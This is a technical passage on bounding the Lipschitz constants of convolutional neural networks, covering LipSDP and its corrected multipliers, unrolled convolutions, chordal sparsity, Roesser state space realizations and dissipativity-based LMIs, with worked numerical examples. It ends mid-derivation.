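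However, LipSDP works with differences, so the pair terms require

(wᵢ − wⱼ)((zᵢ − zⱼ) − (wᵢ − wⱼ)) ≥ 0,

which can be false. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, gave a counterexample with two ReLU neurons. The input of one rises from −1.5 to 0, and its output stays at 0. The input of the other rises from 0 to 1, and so does its output. Thus z = (1.5, 1) and w = (0, 1), and the left-hand side is −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5.

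The reason is that the change in a neuron's output depends on where its input starts, and two neurons' inputs generally start at different values (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020, *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*). The 2019 proof shifted the activation function to each neuron's starting value and then applied a lemma that holds only if all the shifted functions are the same.

The error can produce a badly wrong bound. Pauli, Koch and colleagues also built a network with two tanh neurons,

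f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 1/2,

which closely follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2. Its slope at x = −1 is about 0.93. The 2019 theorem allowed Λ to be the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both input weights of this network are −1, so ΛW₁ = 0. The output weights are −1 and 1, so W₂ᵀW₂ = Λ and the lower right block, 2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂, is Λ itself, whose eigenvalues are 0 and 2. The LMI then holds for every g, however small, and the theorem would "prove" that the function is almost constant.

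The correction is to keep Λ diagonal, which does not affect LipSDP-Neuron or LipSDP-Layer. According to *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*, this correction agrees with a 2002 result by Kulkarni and Safonov. Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that LipSDP-Network's bounds almost coincided with a simple lower estimate of the true constant. Since those bounds can be invalid, their closeness to the lower estimate is not evidence that they are tight.

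Some ways of coupling neurons are valid. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) characterizes every incremental quadratic constraint that a layer of ReLUs satisfies. On a simple network, these constraints gave a tighter Lipschitz bound than the usual ones, so diagonal multipliers can give looser bounds than necessary. But the full set requires certain matrices to be copositive, meaning that their quadratic forms are never negative on vectors with no negative entries. Copositivity is hard to check, and even the simpler constraints on values instead of differences need 2ⁿ copositivity conditions for n neurons. The standard method therefore still uses diagonal multipliers.

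### What unrolling gains

Unrolling needs no new theory, because once the convolution is written as a matrix, the LipSDP proof applies without changes, and so does any later improvement for fully connected networks. Average pooling, which replaces each small group of pixels with its mean, is also linear, so it can be unrolled the same way.

The matrix also describes the layer exactly as the network uses it, including the image size, padding and stride. If a classifier only receives four-pixel signals, the matrix for the kernel (2, 3) has norm 4.70, so a bound of 5 is about 6% too large. The difference is usually smaller for real images, which have many more pixels.

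Unrolling also lets every pixel have its own multiplier. Suppose a network applies the kernel (1, 1), then ReLU, then the kernel (1, −1) on two pixels with zero padding. The unrolled matrices are W₁ with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and W₂ with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Each has norm 1.618, so the product bound is 2.62. The output equals the input when both hidden neurons are on. When only one is on, the network can stretch a difference between inputs by √2 ≈ 1.41, which is its true Lipschitz constant.

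If both pixels must share one multiplier, the best LipSDP bound is 1.5, with the multiplier also equal to 1.5. If the multipliers can differ, we can choose 2 for the first pixel and 1 for the second. With g² = 2, the quadratic form is then

2(d₁ − w₁ − w₂/2)² + 2(d₂ − w₂/2)²,

which is never negative, so LipSDP gives exactly √2. Different multipliers help here because the first hidden pixel affects both outputs and the second affects only one. Pixels near the edges of a larger image differ from those in the middle in a similar way.

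For a given image size, letting the multipliers vary across positions can tighten the bound but never loosen it, because the solver can still set them equal. The state space method for one-dimensional networks shares multipliers across positions. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* acknowledges that this makes it slightly less accurate than LipSDP on the unrolled network, where a layer with c channels and N positions has c × N multipliers instead of c.

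### The size of the matrix

The LMI has one row for every input value and every hidden neuron. An unrolled layer has one neuron per pixel per channel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a padded 3 × 3 layer with 16 output channels has 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 neurons, so the LMI for a network with this single hidden layer has 19,456 rows and about 379 million entries. The unrolled weight matrix has about 50 million entries. Fewer than 1% of them are nonzero, and these are all copies of the same 432 weights.

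Fazlyab and colleagues measured how the solution time grows for fully connected networks with one hidden layer. On a 9-core computer with 16 GB of memory, LipSDP-Neuron took 28 seconds for 1,000 neurons, 82 seconds for 1,500 and 735 seconds for 3,000. Doubling the number of neurons from 1,500 to 3,000 thus multiplied the time by about nine. At that rate, 16,384 neurons would take almost two days, if the memory sufficed. LipSDP-Layer, which uses a single multiplier per layer, cut the time for 3,000 neurons only to 473 seconds, because it has fewer unknowns but an equally large LMI.

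One workaround is to cut a deep network into short pieces, bound each piece with LipSDP and multiply the results. Fazlyab and colleagues used this method to bound a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes. However, multiplying the results reintroduces the looseness of the product bound at every cut. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) also points out that cutting between layers doesn't make wide layers easier to handle, and unrolled convolutions are very wide.

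### Chordal sparsity

It is possible to break up the LMI without loosening the bound. In 2022, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues showed how in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*. Their method uses the zeros in the LipSDP matrix, which come from layers that do not interact directly. A matrix with rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1) illustrates the idea. It has no interaction between the first and third variables, and its quadratic form is

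(a − b)² + (b − c)².

Each term involves only two variables and corresponds to a 2-by-2 positive semidefinite matrix. The middle entry, 2, is split into 1 + 1 between these matrices.

The general theorem describes the zero pattern as a graph, with a vertex for each row and an edge wherever the matrix may have a nonzero entry. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle. For a chordal pattern, the matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, each with nonzero entries only in the rows and columns of a group of vertices where every two are joined by an edge. In LipSDP with diagonal multipliers, these groups are the pairs of consecutive layers. A solver can therefore replace the large LMI with one smaller LMI per pair, require the smaller matrices to add up to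 the original, and obtain the same bound.

Xue and colleagues tested this on 50 random fully connected networks with 5 to 50 layers of 10 to 50 neurons. For the largest network, the decomposition replaces one LMI of about 2,450 rows with smaller LMIs of at most 100 rows each. It was much faster for networks with 20 or more layers, but not necessarily for those with 10 or fewer, where the extra bookkeeping can take more time than the decomposition saves. Their method also has an optional setting that adds pair terms between nearby neurons. Pauli, Koch and colleagues had shown in 2020 that these terms are invalid, so the bound is guaranteed only when the setting is zero.

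Chordal sparsity helps with depth, but in most unrolled networks even two consecutive layers are too large. Two 16-channel layers on CIFAR-10 images need an LMI with 32,768 rows. Later methods that process one layer at a time face the same problem if they start from unrolled matrices. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP as having "severe scalability issues" for the deep and wide networks used in practice. Decomposing the LMI by layers does not exploit the repetition of the kernel within each layer. Fazlyab and colleagues had named exploiting this repetition as future work in 2019.

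## How a convolution is written as a state space system

Because a convolution applies the same kernel at every position, a state space realization can describe the calculation at each position with the same few small matrices.

### Signals in one dimension

In one dimension, the realization has the form

x[i + 1] = A x[i] + B u[i]  
y[i] = C x[i] + D u[i] + b,

where x[i] is the state. The first equation updates the state and the second computes the output. For the kernel (2, 3), the state is the previous input value, so A = 0, B = 1, C = 3 and D = 2. If the input is (1, 2, 0, 1), the state takes the values 0, 1, 2, 0 and the output is (2, 7, 6, 2), as before. Starting with x[0] = 0 has the same effect as zero padding. Circular padding would require the state to start with the last value of the signal, which the sweep has not yet reached.

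A longer kernel requires a state that stores more past inputs. With three weights, the state is (u[i − 2], u[i − 1]). The matrix A has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), so it moves u[i − 1] to the first entry and drops u[i − 2]. B then puts u[i] in the second entry. The output uses C = (K[2], K[1]) and D = K[0]. With several channels, each 0 or 1 in A and B becomes a zero or identity matrix, and the state has c_in r entries, where r is the number of past inputs stored.

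All the trained weights are therefore in C and D, while A and B only shift past inputs. Pauli and colleagues rely on this separation in *LipKernel* to train kernels with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound.

The layer can also store partly finished outputs instead of past inputs. For the same three weights, let p and q be two partial sums that follow

p[i + 1] = K[2] u[i]  
q[i + 1] = p[i] + K[1] u[i]  
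y[i] = q[i] + K[0] u[i] + b.

When r = 2, each input contributes to the current output through K[0], to the next one through K[1] and to the one after that through K[2]. The state can therefore store partial sums of the next r outputs instead of the past r inputs. This takes c_out r numbers rather than c_in r, so the state is smaller when the layer has fewer output channels than input channels. With 64 input channels, 16 output channels and r = 2, it has 32 numbers instead of 128.

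In control theory, a one-dimensional realization is minimal, meaning that no other has fewer states, if and only if it is controllable and observable. It is controllable if suitable inputs can produce every state, and observable if the outputs eventually distinguish any two states. Storing past inputs always gives a controllable realization, which is also observable if K[r] has full column rank. When there are more input channels than output channels, K[r] cannot have full column rank, and the realization is not observable because some changes to the oldest stored input don't affect any output.

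### The Roesser model

In an image, each output depends on pixels in two directions, so one state moving along a line is not enough. Roesser introduced a two-dimensional state space model in 1975, in a paper on linear image processing. Number the rows i₁ = 0, 1, 2, … from top to bottom and the columns i₂ = 0, 1, 2, … from left to right. Each pixel receives a state x₁ from the pixel above and a state x₂ from the pixel on its left. It computes its output and passes new states down and to the right:

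x₁[i₁ + 1, i₂] = A₁₁x₁ + A₁₂x₂ + B₁u  
x₂[i₁, i₂ + 1] = A₂₁x₁ + A₂₂x₂ + B₂u  
y[i₁, i₂] = C₁x₁ + C₂x₂ + Du + b.

All signals on the right-hand side are at pixel [i₁, i₂]. The states entering the top row and the left column are zero.

Gramlich and colleagues proved in 2023 that every two-dimensional convolutional layer has a realization of this kind. They wrote the layer as a transfer function, in which z₁⁻¹ stands for a delay of one row and z₂⁻¹ for a delay of one column. By a known theorem, suitable matrices exist for any such function. They found the matrices with a robust control toolbox that manipulates the transfer function symbolically, but this method is too slow for the large layers of current networks.

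### The construction for images

In *State space representations of the Roesser type for convolutional layers*, Pauli and colleagues gave a formula that copies the kernel's weights directly into the matrices. For a 2 × 2 kernel with one input channel, one output channel and no bias, it reads

x₁[i₁ + 1, i₂] = K[1,1] x₂[i₁, i₂] + K[1,0] u[i₁, i₂]  
x₂[i₁, i₂ + 1] = u[i₁, i₂]  
y[i₁, i₂] = x₁[i₁, i₂] + K[0,1] x₂[i₁, i₂] + K[0,0] u[i₁, i₂].

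We can check the realization by substitution. The second equation makes x₂[i₁, i₂] the pixel on the left, u[i₁, i₂ − 1]. Substituting this into the first equation gives x₁[i₁, i₂] = K[1,1] u[i₁ − 1, i₂ − 1] + K[1,0] u[i₁ − 1, i₂], the complete contribution of the row above. Substituting both states into the third equation gives the four terms of the convolution.

Take the kernel with K[0,0] = 1, K[0,1] = 2, K[1,0] = 3 and K[1,1] = 4, and an image with the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). The sweep goes as follows:

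| Pixel | Input u | x₁ from above | x₂ from the left | Output y | Passed down | Passed right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| [0, 1] | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| [1, 0] | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| [1, 1] | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 3 | 1 |

The convolution formula gives the same last output, 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 11.

The transfer function shows why one number in each direction is enough. It can be grouped as

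K[0,0] + K[0,1] z₂⁻¹ + z₁⁻¹ (K[1,0] + K[1,1] z₂⁻¹).

Both rows of the kernel use the same column delay of the input. The layer can add the terms in the bracket and then apply the row delay only to their sum.

Larger kernels combine the two kinds of memory from the one-dimensional case. Along the row, x₂ stores past inputs. Down the columns, x₁ stores partial sums. For a 3 × 3 kernel, x₂ holds the two previous pixels of the row, s = u[i₁, i₂ − 2] and t = u[i₁, i₂ − 1], and x₁ holds two partial sums, p and q. The sums follow

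p[i₁ + 1, i₂] = K[2,2] s + K[2,1] t + K[2,0] u  
q[i₁ + 1, i₂] = p + K[1,2] s + K[1,1] t + K[1,0] u  
y[i₁, i₂] = q + K[0,2] s + K[0,1] t + K[0,0] u + b.

Each line applies one row of the kernel to the current row of the image. The result for K[2, ·] reaches the output two rows later, the result for K[1, ·] one row later, and the result for K[0, ·] immediately.

In matrix form, the weights fill A₁₂, B₁, C₂ and D, and the other blocks contain only zeros and ones. A₂₁ is always zero because the stored pixels do not depend on the partial sums, so A is block triangular. Pauli and colleagues use this structure to invert the matrix in the transfer function explicitly and prove the formula for kernels of any size.

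### The number of states

Let r₁ and r₂ be the kernel's height and width minus one. The vertical state contains r₁ partial sums with c_out numbers each, and the horizontal state contains r₂ pixels with c_in numbers each. The total is

c_out r₁ + c_in r₂.

For a 3 × 3 kernel with 64 input and 64 output channels, the state space system has 128 + 128 = 256 states. The matrix that combines A, B, C and D is 320 × 320 and has 102,400 entries, of which 36,864 are the kernel's weights. On a 32 × 32 image, the unrolled matrix of the same layer has 65,536 rows and columns and about 4.3 billion entries. Doubling the image's height and width multiplies the number of entries in the unrolled matrix by 16 but leaves the state space matrices unchanged.

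The 256 states are those at one pixel. Running the sweep row by row on a computer would require storing the vertical states of a whole row, which for this layer means 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers. However, the realization is meant for proofs, which use only the equations at one pixel.

Pauli and colleagues proved that no Roesser realization has fewer states if two conditions hold: the layer has equally many input and output channels, and the corner matrix K[r₁, r₂] has full rank. The idea of the proof is to replace the row delay and the column delay by a single delay. This turns any Roesser realization into a one-dimensional realization with the same number of states. The 2 × 2 kernel becomes the one-dimensional kernel

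(K[0,0], K[0,1] + K[1,0], K[1,1]).

If K[1,1] is not zero, this filter needs at least two states, because its output depends on an input two steps earlier. The construction uses exactly two. In general, the last coefficient of the one-dimensional kernel is K[r₁, r₂], at delay r₁ + r₂. If c_in = c_out = c and this matrix has full rank, the system needs at least c(r₁ + r₂) states.

Varoufakis, Paraskevopoulos and Antoniou (1987) had already published the single-channel version of this construction in *On the Minimal State-Space Realizations…* for two-dimensional filters without feedback, a class that includes convolutional layers. They read the matrices off a block diagram.

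The rank condition is mild, since a square matrix of arbitrary real numbers almost always has full rank. Requiring equal channel numbers is more restrictive, because many networks change the number of channels from layer to layer. For a 3 × 3 kernel that maps 3 colour channels to 16, the construction gives 16 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 38 states. Storing only input pixels takes 24 states. The horizontal state again holds two pixels, or 6 numbers, and the vertical state holds the window's six pixels in the two rows above, or 18 numbers.

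Pauli and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may not be minimal when the numbers of input and output channels differ, and name the general case as the next step. This may be hard, because finding minimal realizations of general two-dimensional transfer functions was still unsolved when Gramlich and colleagues reviewed the problem in 2023. Two-dimensional systems have several competing definitions of controllability and observability, and the one-dimensional test for minimality does not carry over under any of them.

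### Other realizations of the same layer

Even a minimal realization is not unique. For the kernel (2, 3), the state could be ten times the previous input, with B = 10 and C = 0.3, and the outputs would be the same. More generally, one can multiply each of the two Roesser states by any invertible matrix and adjust the system matrices to compensate.

Gramlich and colleagues also describe a realization that is easy to understand but larger than necessary. At each pixel, x₁ holds all the pixels of the kernel window in earlier rows, and x₂ all those in earlier columns. For a kernel with r₁ = r₂ = r and c input channels, each state has c r(r + 1) entries. The 64-channel 3 × 3 layer needs 384 per direction and 768 altogether, three times as many as the later construction.

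The extra numbers are duplicates. For a 2 × 2 kernel with one channel, x₁ contains u[i₁ − 1, i₂] and u[i₁ − 1, i₂ − 1], while x₂ contains u[i₁, i₂ − 1] and a second copy of u[i₁ − 1, i₂ − 1]. No input can make the two copies differ, so the realization is not controllable. Gramlich and colleagues recommended reducing it with a toolbox, although the unreduced realization gave tighter Lipschitz bounds in their experiment.

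There is also an alternative to the Roesser model itself. Fornasini and Marchesini (1978), in *Doubly-Indexed Dynamical Systems*, use a single state x for both directions. Each pixel computes its state from those of the pixels above and on the left:

x[i₁ + 1, i₂ + 1] = A₁ x[i₁, i₂ + 1] + A₂ x[i₁ + 1, i₂] + B₁ u[i₁, i₂ + 1] + B₂ u[i₁ + 1, i₂].

Every Roesser model can be written in Fornasini-Marchesini form by stacking x₁ and x₂ into one vector. A₁ and B₁ then contain the coefficients of the Roesser equation for x₁ with zeros below them, and A₂ and B₂ contain those of the equation for x₂ with zeros above them. Fornasini and Marchesini therefore present their model as including earlier ones. Gramlich and colleagues regard the two models as equally expressive and chose Roesser's partly because it gave tighter bounds.

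### The direction of the sweep

A state space system is causal, which means its state depends only on inputs the sweep has already passed. In the Roesser model, x₁[i₁, i₂] can depend only on pixels in earlier rows that are in the same column or further left, and x₂[i₁, i₂] can depend only on pixels in earlier columns that are in the same row or higher up. Together with the current pixel, these pixels cover the rectangle between the top left corner and [i₁, i₂].

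An image has no such order, but a kernel centred on the current pixel fits the sweep after the index shift described earlier. Pauli and colleagues point out that the sweep can start from any of the image's four corners.

If we sweep from right to left with the kernel (2, 3), the output 2u[i] + 3u[i − 1] is complete only when we reach u[i − 1], and by then u[i] is the stored value. The weights therefore swap places, with D = 3 and C = 2, and each output appears one position further left. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the same in both directions.

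Rocha and Willems (1991), in *Controllability of 2-D Systems*, constructed state space realizations for controllable two-dimensional systems without assuming causality, so the theory does not always require a sweep. The work on convolutional layers uses causal realizations, which lose no generality because the kernel is finite and can always be shifted.

### Strides, dilation and higher dimensions

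A layer with a stride of 2 does not fit the state space equations directly. In these equations, shifting the input by one position shifts the output by one position, but a strided layer's output shifts by one position only when the input shifts by two. The solution is to group the input into pairs and treat each pair as one position with twice as many channels.

For the kernel (2, 3) with a stride of 2, the output is y[i] = 2u[2i] + 3u[2i − 1]. The pair at position i is (u[2i], u[2i + 1]). The state stores the second member of the previous pair, so the equations become

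x[i + 1] = u[2i + 1]  
y[i] = 3x[i] + 2u[2i].

The input (1, 2, 0, 1) forms the pairs (1, 2) and (0, 1). The state is 0 and then 2, and the output is (2, 6), the same as for the strided layer earlier. Regrouping only rearranges the input's numbers and does not change its norm, so any Lipschitz bound for the regrouped layer also holds for the original.

With a stride of 2 in both directions, each 2 × 2 image patch becomes one position with 4c_in channels. For a 3 × 3 kernel, Pauli and colleagues obtain a realization with c_out + 2c_in states, after shifting the output by one pixel. With 64 channels in and out, this gives 192 states, compared with 256 for a stride of 1, because four of the nine pixels in the window now belong to the current input. If the stride equals the kernel's width and height, the windows do not overlap, so a suitable shift puts each window inside a single patch and the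 layer needs no state.

Dilation spreads the kernel by leaving gaps between the pixels it uses. Filling these gaps with zero weights gives a larger kernel, to which the usual construction applies. A 3 × 3 kernel with a gap of one pixel becomes a 5 × 5 kernel, so r₁ and r₂ double from 2 to 4 and the 64-channel layer needs 512 states. Although 16 of the 25 weight matrices are zero, 512 states is still minimal when the corner matrix has full rank, because the theorem puts no condition on the other weights.

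For videos and three-dimensional medical scans, the Roesser model has a third state, x₃, for the third direction. One of the three states stores partial sums and the other two store pixels. With a 2 × 2 × 2 kernel, x₁ holds one partial sum, x₂ holds two pixels and x₃ holds one, so the total state dimension is c_out + 3c_in. Pauli and colleagues' general formula for any number of dimensions gives x₂ only one pixel here, but their worked example correctly gives it two.

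The pixel memory grows quickly with the number of dimensions. For a 3 × 3 × 3 kernel, the states must store the partial sums and every pixel in a two-dimensional slice of the window except the current pixel. This requires 2c_out + 8c_in states, or 640 for 64 input and 64 output channels.

### Trained state space layers

Machine learning researchers also use "state space model" for a type of layer in sequence models such as S4 (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2022) and Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2024), which process text, audio and other long sequences. Those layers are designed as state space systems, whereas a convolutional layer is an ordinary convolution that is written in state space form only to analyse it.

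The main mathematical difference is how long an input stays in the state. In a one-dimensional convolution, A only shifts stored values, so every input disappears after r steps. A trained state space layer learns how quickly its memory fades. For example, the system

x[i + 1] = 0.5 x[i] + u[i]  
y[i] = x[i]

responds to a single 1 with the outputs 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The response never becomes exactly zero, so no finite kernel describes this layer on signals of every length.

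*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) handles convolutional and state space layers in one framework. It defines a state space layer by fixed matrices A, B, C and D and a bias. This definition covers S4 but not Mamba, because some of Mamba's matrices change with the input. The paper also notes that a state space layer always runs in the direction of time, whereas the analyst can choose the direction for a convolution.

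## The case for state space: dissipativity and integral quadratic constraints

Although a convolution is easiest to analyse one frequency at a time, a state space realization describes it one position at a time, which is the easiest way to analyse ReLU. A single inequality can therefore cover the convolution and the activation together. If that inequality holds for all possible values at one position, summing it over the image gives a Lipschitz bound for images of every size.

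The inequality comes from dissipativity theory, which Jan Willems developed to explain more fundamentally why feedback interconnections are stable, according to *Stability analysis by dynamic dissipation inequalities* (2018).

### Energy passing through an image

A system is dissipative if the energy it stores never grows by more than the energy supplied to it. This energy is a bookkeeping device and need not be physical. The supply rate s(u, y) is the energy supplied at one position, as a function of the input and output there. The storage function V(x) is the stored energy, as a function of the state, and is never negative. To prove a Lipschitz bound g, Gramlich and colleagues choose the supply rate

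s(u, y) = g²‖u‖² − ‖y‖²,

so that inputs add energy and outputs remove it.

The Roesser model has two states, so it needs two storage functions: V₁ for the state that moves down the image and V₂ for the state that moves to the right. The dissipation inequality is

V₁(x₁[i₁ + 1, i₂]) + V₂(x₂[i₁, i₂ + 1]) ≤ V₁(x₁[i₁, i₂]) + V₂(x₂[i₁, i₂]) + s(u[i₁, i₂], y[i₁, i₂]).

The energy leaving a pixel is thus at most the energy arriving from above and from the left, plus the energy supplied at the pixel.

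Now add up these inequalities over an image with N₁ rows and N₂ columns. The energy that one pixel passes down is on the left-hand side of its own inequality and on the right-hand side of the inequality for the pixel below, so it cancels. The energy passed to the right cancels in the same way along each row. Only the edges of the image remain:

energy leaving at the bottom and right ≤ energy entering at the top and left + Σ s(u, y).

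The states entering the image are zero, so no energy enters there, and the energy leaving can't be negative. Therefore Σ (g²‖u‖² − ‖y‖²) ≥ 0, so the output's norm is at most g times the input's. The one-pixel inequality does not contain N₁ or N₂, so the bound holds for every image size. The difference between two inputs obeys the same equations without the bias, so g is also a Lipschitz bound.

A small example is the 2 × 2 kernel whose four weights are all 1. In the realization from the previous section, each pixel passes x₂ + u down and u to the right, and its output is x₁ + x₂ + u. The layer multiplies a constant image by 4 away from the edges, so no bound below 4 can hold for all sizes. The storage functions V₁ = 2x₁² and V₂ = 8x₂² prove that 4 is enough. With g = 4, the right-hand side of the dissipation inequality exceeds the left-hand side by

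(x₁ − x₂ − u)² + 4(x₂ − u)²,

which is never negative. For the image with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), the energy account is as follows.

| Pixel | Input u | Output y | Energy arriving | Energy supplied, 16u² − y² | Energy leaving | Energy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| [0, 1] | 2 | 3 | 8 | 55 | 50 | 13 |
| [1, 0] | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| [1, 1] | 1 | 4 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

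At pixel [1, 0], the input is 0 and the output is 1, so the supply is negative. No fixed multiple of the input at that pixel could bound the output. The inequality still holds because energy stored in the row above offsets the negative supply. Over the whole image, the supply is 69, of which 42 leaves at the bottom and right edges and 27 is lost.

### The test for one layer

To use this method, we need a way to find the storage functions. If V(x) = xᵀPx for a symmetric matrix P, the dissipation inequality compares two quadratic forms in x and u. Let M be the matrix with block rows (A, B) and (C, D), which turns the vector (x, u) into the next state and the output. The inequality holds for all x and u exactly when

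diag(P, g²I) − Mᵀ diag(P, I) M

is positive semidefinite. The first term gives the energy stored now plus g²‖u‖², and the second gives the energy stored at the next step plus ‖y‖². This matrix is linear in P and g², so minimizing g² is an SDP. For images, P consists of two diagonal blocks, P₁ and P₂, one for each direction. Anyone implementing the 2023 paper by Gramlich and colleagues should note that the sentence after its LMI theorem reverses the signs of the two supply terms, although the supply rate defined earlier in the paper is correct.

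For the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1), the state is the previous input, with A = 0 and B = C = D = 1. The LMI requires the matrix with rows

(P − 1, −1)  
(−1, g² − P − 1)

to be positive semidefinite. P must therefore be greater than 1, and the determinant condition gives

g² ≥ P + 1 + 1/(P − 1).

The right-hand side is smallest at P = 2, where it equals 4. The SDP therefore returns P = 2 and g = 2, the layer's exact norm. The whole proof is the identity

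2x² + 4u² − 2u² − (x + u)² = (x − u)².

If we only want to prove g² = 5, any P between about 1.38 and 3.62 works.

For the kernel (2, 3), the LMI has the solution P = 15 and g = 5. Unlike the unrolled matrix, the LMI gives a Lipschitz constant that holds for all input lengths, and its matrix has only two rows.

Pauli and colleagues point out that the same test applies to trained state space layers, since the proof does not depend on the structure of A. For the layer x[i + 1] = 0.5x[i] + u[i], y[i] = x[i] from the previous section, the solution is again P = 2 and g = 2, and the leftover term is ½(x − 2u)². This layer has no finite kernel on signals of unlimited length, so bounds that rearrange a kernel's weights into a matrix do not apply to it.

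### The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma

The kernel-based approach computes the norm of a layer as the largest value of σ₁(F(ω)) over all frequencies. The LMI contains no frequency variable, but the two are equivalent in one dimension.

One direction takes only a few lines. Suppose P satisfies the LMI and the input is the wave u[i] = v e^{jωi}. The state is then also a wave, so from one position to the next only its phase changes, and the stored energy stays the same. The storage terms cancel, and the dissipation inequality becomes

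‖F(ω)v‖² ≤ g²‖v‖².

This works for every ω, so one matrix P proves the bound at all frequencies. For the kernel (1, 1), the leftover term |x − u|² gives the gap between the squared bound and the layer's squared gain at each frequency. On a unit-amplitude wave, it equals |e^{−jω} − 1|² = 2 − 2cos ω, which is 4 − |F(ω)|². The gap vanishes at ω = 0, where the layer doubles its input.

Conversely, if σ₁(F(ω)) ≤ g at every frequency, then a suitable P exists. This direction is harder to prove and is known as the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov (KYP) lemma. *Frequency Theorem for discrete time stochastic system with multiplicative noise* (2011) credits Yakubovich with the first version, in 1962, and Szegő and Kalman with the discrete-time version, in 1963. *Phase Analysis of MIMO LTI Systems* (2019) describes the lemma as an equivalence between infinitely many frequency inequalities and one finite-dimensional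 LMI.

One-dimensional convolutions meet the lemma's conditions. For strict inequalities, the version in *Robust and structure exploiting optimization algorithms* (2019) requires that A have no eigenvalues on the unit circle. In a convolution, every input leaves the state after r steps, so all eigenvalues of A are zero. To obtain the smallest g exactly, we need the non-strict version, which holds if the realization is controllable, as *A frequency-domain analysis of inexact gradient methods* (2019) explains. The realization that stores past inputs is always controllable, so the SDP returns exactly the largest value of σ₁(F(ω)). For images, a solution of the LMI still proves a valid bound, but that bound can be higher than the largest value over all frequencies.

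For a single layer, state space offers little advantage over kernel-based methods, which already come within a few percent of the exact norm, usually with far less computation. The LMI accounts for peaks between sampled frequencies, but so does the correction factor described earlier. The LMI's main advantage is that it can be extended to include activations.

### A network as a Lur'e system

To put a whole network in state space form, we write the equations of all its layers together and separate out the activation functions. At each position, let the vector z contain the inputs to all the activations and let w contain their outputs, so that w = φ(z). This is the only nonlinear part. Apart from the biases, the next states, the network's output y and the vector z are linear functions of the current states, the network's input u and the vector w.

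Since the 1940s, control theorists have studied linear dynamical systems connected to a static nonlinearity in this way, which they call Lur'e systems. According to Gramlich and colleagues, Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor showed in a 1995 book that neural networks have this form, and researchers returned to the idea nearly three decades later to bound Lipschitz constants. Gramlich and colleagues introduced a two-dimensional version for convolutional networks.

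In a general Lur'e system, z depends on w and w depends on z, so there may be no solution or several. Here there is always exactly one, because each layer's activations depend only on earlier layers, so we can compute the layers in order.

For a Lipschitz bound, we compare two input signals. The differences obey the same linear equations without the biases, but the activations are less convenient. If z′ is the activation input for the first signal and z is now the difference, then the difference in the activation outputs is

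w = φ(z′ + z) − φ(z′).

This function of z changes from position to position because z′ does. Gramlich and colleagues therefore look for a proof that works for every possible z′. They can use the slope constraint w(z − w) ≥ 0, derived earlier for LipSDP, because it holds for every z′.

The proof needs a storage function V and a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 for each activation such that

V(next state) ≤ V(current state) + g²‖u‖² − ‖y‖² − 2 Σ λₖwₖ(zₖ − wₖ)

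for all values of the states, u and w. In this robust dissipation inequality, w is a free variable and the activation function no longer appears. For signals that the network can produce, the last sum is at least zero, so dropping it from the right-hand side leaves the ordinary dissipation inequality. Adding up over all positions then proves that g is a Lipschitz bound. With quadratic storage, the test is again an LMI. Its unknowns are g², the storage matrix and one multiplier per channel, shared by all positions.

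In this model, the signals between layers can spread beyond the edges of the image, but practical networks crop them after each layer. The proof still holds with cropping, because cropping sets w to zero outside the image, and w = 0 satisfies the slope constraint for any z.

### A two-layer example

Suppose a network applies the kernel (1, 1), then ReLU, then the kernel (1, −1). Each convolution has norm 2, so the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is 4. On two pixels, the constant was √2, but here we want a bound that holds for signals of every length.

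Let a be the previous input and b the previous activation output. For the differences between two signals, the equations are

next a = u  
next b = w  
z = a + u  
y = w − b.

Choose the multiplier λ = 2 and the storage function

V(a, b) = 4a² − 4ab + 2b².

It equals (2a − b)² + b², so it is never negative. With g = 2, the right-hand side of the robust dissipation inequality minus the left-hand side is

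V(a, b) + 4u² − (w − b)² − 4w(a + u − w) − V(u, w).

After we multiply this out, all the terms that contain u cancel and the rest is

4a² + b² + w² − 4ab − 4aw + 2bw = (2a − b − w)².

A square is never negative, so 2 is a Lipschitz bound for every signal length, half the product bound.

This bound is exact. If every ReLU is on for both signals, then

y[i] = (u[i] + u[i − 1]) − (u[i − 1] + u[i − 2]) = u[i] − u[i − 2].

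If the first signal is 10 at every position and the second is the first plus the repeating pattern 1, 0, −1, 0, then all the ReLUs stay on and the output difference is 1, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 0 and so on. For signals with 200 entries, the norm of the output difference is 1.992 times the norm of the input difference, and this ratio approaches 2 as the signals get longer.

The term −4ab is essential to this proof. Suppose we allow only separate storage for the two layers, V = pa² + qb². The robust dissipation inequality then requires

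2λ − 1 − q − 1/(q − 1) ≥ λ²(1/p + 1/(g² − p)),

with q > 1 and p between 0 and g². The best choices are q = 2, which makes the left-hand side 2λ − 4, and p = g²/2, which makes the right-hand side 4λ²/g². This leaves

g² ≥ 2λ²/(λ − 2),

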